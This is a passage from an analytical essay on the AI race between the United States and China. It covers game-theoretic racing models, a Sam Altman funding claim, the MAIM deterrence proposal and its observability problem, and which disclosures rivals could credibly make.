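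Sources with commercial interests are a particular problem in AI, because the companies know more than the government. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, summarises a New Yorker report on a 2017 meeting between Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, and American intelligence officials. He reportedly told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. He reportedly answered "I've heard things" when they asked for evidence.

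Altman may have believed it. But someone seeking that much money would be nearly as likely to pass on such a rumour if it were false as if it were true, so hearing it from him should have barely changed the officials' estimate. If he had named a laboratory or given a budget figure, they could have checked it.

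## How better information changes a race

When two rivals learn more about each other, both change what they do, and the result can be more dangerous for both. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models of a race, in which the effect on danger depends on what the rivals learn and how much a small lead is worth.

### Three levels of knowledge

The usual starting point is the model of a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

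A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. They thought AI developers in 2013 were close to the first condition, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build.

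Take two teams that know everything, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard then gets 1 − e. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ / e.

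The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so under the paper's formula it chooses a safety level of Δ / e (its lead divided by enmity), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses safety of c / (1 + e), again up to 1, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. With enmity of 1, a team whose capability is 1.8 chooses safety of 0.9. If it has the higher capability, it wins and the risk is 10%, however close its rival is. If both teams can see everything, the race becomes much more dangerous when they are close and safer when one is far ahead. The same leader cuts its safety to 0.1 if its rival's capability is 1.7, which raises the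 risk to 90%, but chooses complete safety if the rival's is 0.3, which removes the risk.

The table averages the risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have, using the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

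In the top two rows, each extra piece of knowledge raises the risk. Doubling µ, which makes skill count for more and corner-cutting for less, cuts the risk to a quarter when teams know only their own capability, but only roughly halves it when they know everything. The risk falls more with private knowledge because a risky winner then has to be a weak team that beat an even weaker one, while with full knowledge the two teams only have to be close in capability. The bottom row is an exception, which Armstrong and his colleagues also point out. When enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

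The United States and China know that their best public AI models are three to seven months apart. If a few months is a small gap, they are in the situation that is most dangerous in this model of a race.

### How much a small lead is worth

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption and let luck play a part. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

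1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose that two equally capable states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52% if m is 1, to 65% if m is 6 and to 88% if m is 20.

A state that discovers a close rival therefore has a strong reason to cut corners in a decisive race and hardly any in an indecisive one. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the older model, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

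Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases:

- In the missile race, the gap was large but hidden. Americans wrongly feared that they were behind, and had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.
- In the space race, the gap was small and public. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.
- South Africa built its atomic bombs in secret, and no rival raced to match them.
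- Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see how far behind they are and don't try to catch up.

These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because the researchers chose one for each combination of gap and secrecy. South Africa is the weakest case, because its neighbours had little prospect of building a bomb and so probably wouldn't have raced even if they had known about its programme.

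Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they put far more money into building it. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure helps most early in a race and does the most harm near the end.

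For AI, the value of m depends on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. A lead of a few weeks might be decisive if one is, but even a year's lead might not matter much if AI spreads through the economy as electricity did. The model assumes that both states agree on m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes m is high. So to judge whether disclosure is safe, an American official needs to know what Chinese leaders believe about superintelligence, as well as how good China's AI models are.

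In both basic models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk of disaster too, which is more realistic for AI, both states take fewer precautions under all three conditions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

The models also treat a large gap as reducing risk, which may be wrong between bitter enemies. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable. In an earlier model by the same group, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A desperate laggard may gamble on the risky technology, so telling a hostile rival that it is hopelessly behind could be a mistake.

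### Learning what a rival fears

All these results are about knowledge of capabilities. Knowledge of the danger, or of how much a rival fears it, can have the opposite effect.

Enmity in the first model is the loss from a rival's success as a share of the loss from a disaster. If a state learns that the loss from a disaster would be twice as large as it had thought, its enmity halves, even if it likes its rival no better. In the example above, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the risk from 80% to 60%.

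The laggard's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, since the laggard decides whether to overtake. If Chinese leaders came to fear a disaster twice as much, American developers could double their safety level and still win, but they would have to know about the change. If they still believed that the Chinese would risk anything to win, they would leave their safety level at 0.2, and the greater fear in Beijing would not make the race safer.

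Beliefs about danger also determine whether a state should care what its rival intends. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) compares the payoffs assumed by advocates of racing with its own estimates. The first two rows of the table give the paper's numbers, which are meant mainly as rankings. The last two rows extend the comparison to greater danger.

| Danger of racing | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
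|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (advocates of racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race |
| Higher (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race if there is any chance that the rival will |
| Higher still | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Race if that chance is above 50% |
| Extreme | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Hold back |

Intelligence about a rival's intentions matters when a state sees the danger as neither low nor extreme, because it will race regardless if it sees the danger as low and hold back regardless if it sees it as extreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, with their numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing still never does worse than holding back, and the slightest suspicion of the rival makes racing the better choice. Their case against racing is stronger if the danger is as great as in the third row. They allow for this, noting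 that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

### A race that starts by mistake

In the middle rows, a state that wrongly believes its rival is racing will start to race. The rival will see this and may start racing too, which will seem to confirm the first state's belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could make racing a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argued in 2025 that no true AGI race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies still published their models' weights.

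Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make the same case a year later. They think the story of a race is mainly American, that technology companies with an interest in it do much of the lobbying, and that it could push China into a contest it hasn't yet joined. Their view is plausible for the Chinese government but fits less well with Zhipu's plan for self-training AI or Alibaba's talk of superintelligence, although a Chinese official could reply that these companies are copying Silicon Valley.

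What one side considers reasonable hedging can also look like aggression to the other, as the essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* on the AI Prospects blog points out. A government may reserve chips for an emergency AGI programme as insurance, but a foreign analyst who finds out may see it as a sign of a race.

The main counterargument is that underestimating a rival is worse than overestimating it. A needless race wastes money and adds risk, but failing to detect a Chinese project could leave the United States permanently subordinate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also be good for safety, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that Washington would choose to use its lead that way and that China would let the United States reach superintelligence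 without going to war.

If failing to respond to a rival's programme would do nine times as much harm as racing over a false alarm, a government should start racing whenever it puts the chance of such a programme above 10%. But if two rivals follow this rule and each puts the chance at 11%, both will race, even though each thinks the other probably isn't racing. The rule treats the harm from a false alarm as small and fixed, but racing over one may lead the rival to start a real programme. Once that risk is included, the threshold should be a good deal higher than 10%.

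Overestimates of a rival's progress have spurred weapons work before. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### How American aims look from China

A Chinese analyst who wants proof that the United States is racing can quote many American statements. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The administration's 2025 plan for AI has "Winning the Race" in its title. In September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The analyst would find more mixed evidence in American conduct, since Washington has at times loosened its chip controls, and in 2025 it moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

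The Chinese interpretations described earlier, from *China Daily*'s commentary to Chen Yixin's essay, mostly explain American policy as an effort to stay dominant. The American president says the United States wants to stay ahead, so that much is hardly a misreading. *China Daily*'s claim that American fear of losing control of AI is a tactic is more doubtful. Many Americans likewise regard Chinese warnings as a tactic. If each government dismisses the other's fears as propaganda, neither can learn that the other might accept limits, and the leader in the model above needlessly keeps its safety low.

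State media aren't a reliable guide to what Chinese intelligence analysts tell Xi. In private, the analysts may be more alarmed, or may distinguish between the White House, which wants to win, and the American researchers who want to slow down. American agencies could try to discover what the analysts tell him, which is arguably as useful to know as the number of Huawei's chips.

The United States and China may not agree on what they are competing for, according to a background paper for a September 2025 meeting on AGI at the US Capitol. If so, Beijing might see American data centres as a bid for industrial power, while Washington might see Chinese factory robots as steps towards AGI. The paper, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), gives an American view of China, so mirror-imaging could affect it too.

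### Deterrence that depends on seeing

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using threats to prevent a race. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would make such a bid.

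Nuclear deterrence works after an attack, when the victim strikes back. MAIM has to work before a rival finishes, so each state must see a dangerous project in time and tell it apart from an ordinary one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that it could:

1. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter more.
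2. A breakthrough could come faster than an agency can detect it and officials can decide what to do.
3. Development is spread over many laboratories and sites.
4. The necessary spying would itself raise tensions, and the same access could be used to steal the technology.

The article gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials mistake for a superintelligence project and sabotage. The risk of such a false alarm grows over time. If each of two states has a 5% chance every year of seeing a dangerous project where there is none, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 64%. Even at 1% a year, it is 18%. A 1% rate looks very optimistic, because the satellite methods described earlier can't show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

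Other critics make similar points. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point says great powers would probably not recognise the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crossed it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that improving algorithms will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so deterrence could only buy time.

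They also think MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that sees AI as a technology like electricity wouldn't know that its new data centre had crossed a line, and might mistake an attack on the centre for the start of an ordinary war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to the critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into lasting dominance, so threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and the right measures could make them more stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the alternative is a world without threats. But it doesn't solve the problem of visibility, because a state likely to attack out of fear needs reliable information even more than one that isn't.

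MAIM also gives states a reason to hide their progress. Under nuclear deterrence, a country benefits if its enemies know that it has working missiles, but under MAIM, a country close to superintelligence benefits if its rivals think it is years away. AI Frontiers expects that states might spread disinformation to understate their progress. Rivals would then find it hard to believe even a true statement that a project was far behind.

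### What a state can credibly reveal

A rival should believe a disclosure only to the extent that a state with something to hide would be less likely to make it. Nearly any government would say that it isn't racing, so such a statement is almost no evidence. Opening data centres to inspectors is stronger evidence. Suppose a rival puts the chance that a state is secretly racing at 50%, and thinks the state would admit inspectors 60% of the time if it weren't racing and 10% of the time if it were. If the state admits them, the rival should lower its estimate to 14%, even before the inspectors have looked at anything.

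Capabilities are the easiest thing to prove. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were empty, but anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik. Mathematicians can likewise check the proofs in OpenAI's mathematics papers of October 2026 without access to the model that wrote them. But proof of capability can make a close race worse.

It is harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built six atomic bombs and dismantled them, and it let international inspectors examine its records and sites. The inspectors could compare the remaining uranium with records of how much the plant had produced. A state that said it had deleted a dangerous AI model couldn't offer comparable evidence, because a copy might exist on a disk somewhere.

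| What a state reveals | Why a rival might believe it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What its best model can do | The rival can test the model or check its results | If the race is close, both sides may cut corners |
| How many chips it has, and where | Inspectors can count them | The rival learns what to sabotage |
| Dangerous behaviour in its own models | The admission is embarrassing | The rival may suspect a trick to slow it down |
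| Its safety methods | The rival can try them | Both sides may use the extra safety to go faster |
| That it has paused | Inspectors or records from the chips could confirm it | The rival may use the time to catch up |

Safety methods are probably the best information to share first. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing solutions to alignment, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and sharing would also signal a wish to avoid a race. The signal is fairly credible, because a rival can check that the method works. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which would cancel some of the benefit. Some alignment methods also make models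 more useful, so a government might hesitate to share them.

Disclosing bad news is valuable too, since developers in both countries may rely on the same methods. Chinese developers would be more likely to believe an American company's report of a failure if they could reproduce the failure on their own models, so the company would do better to share the test than to issue a press release.

A state could also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, because the leader stops sharing if the laggard cheats. But when the prize for winning is large, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. The leader must also be able to detect cheating, which for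 AI would again mean inspections.
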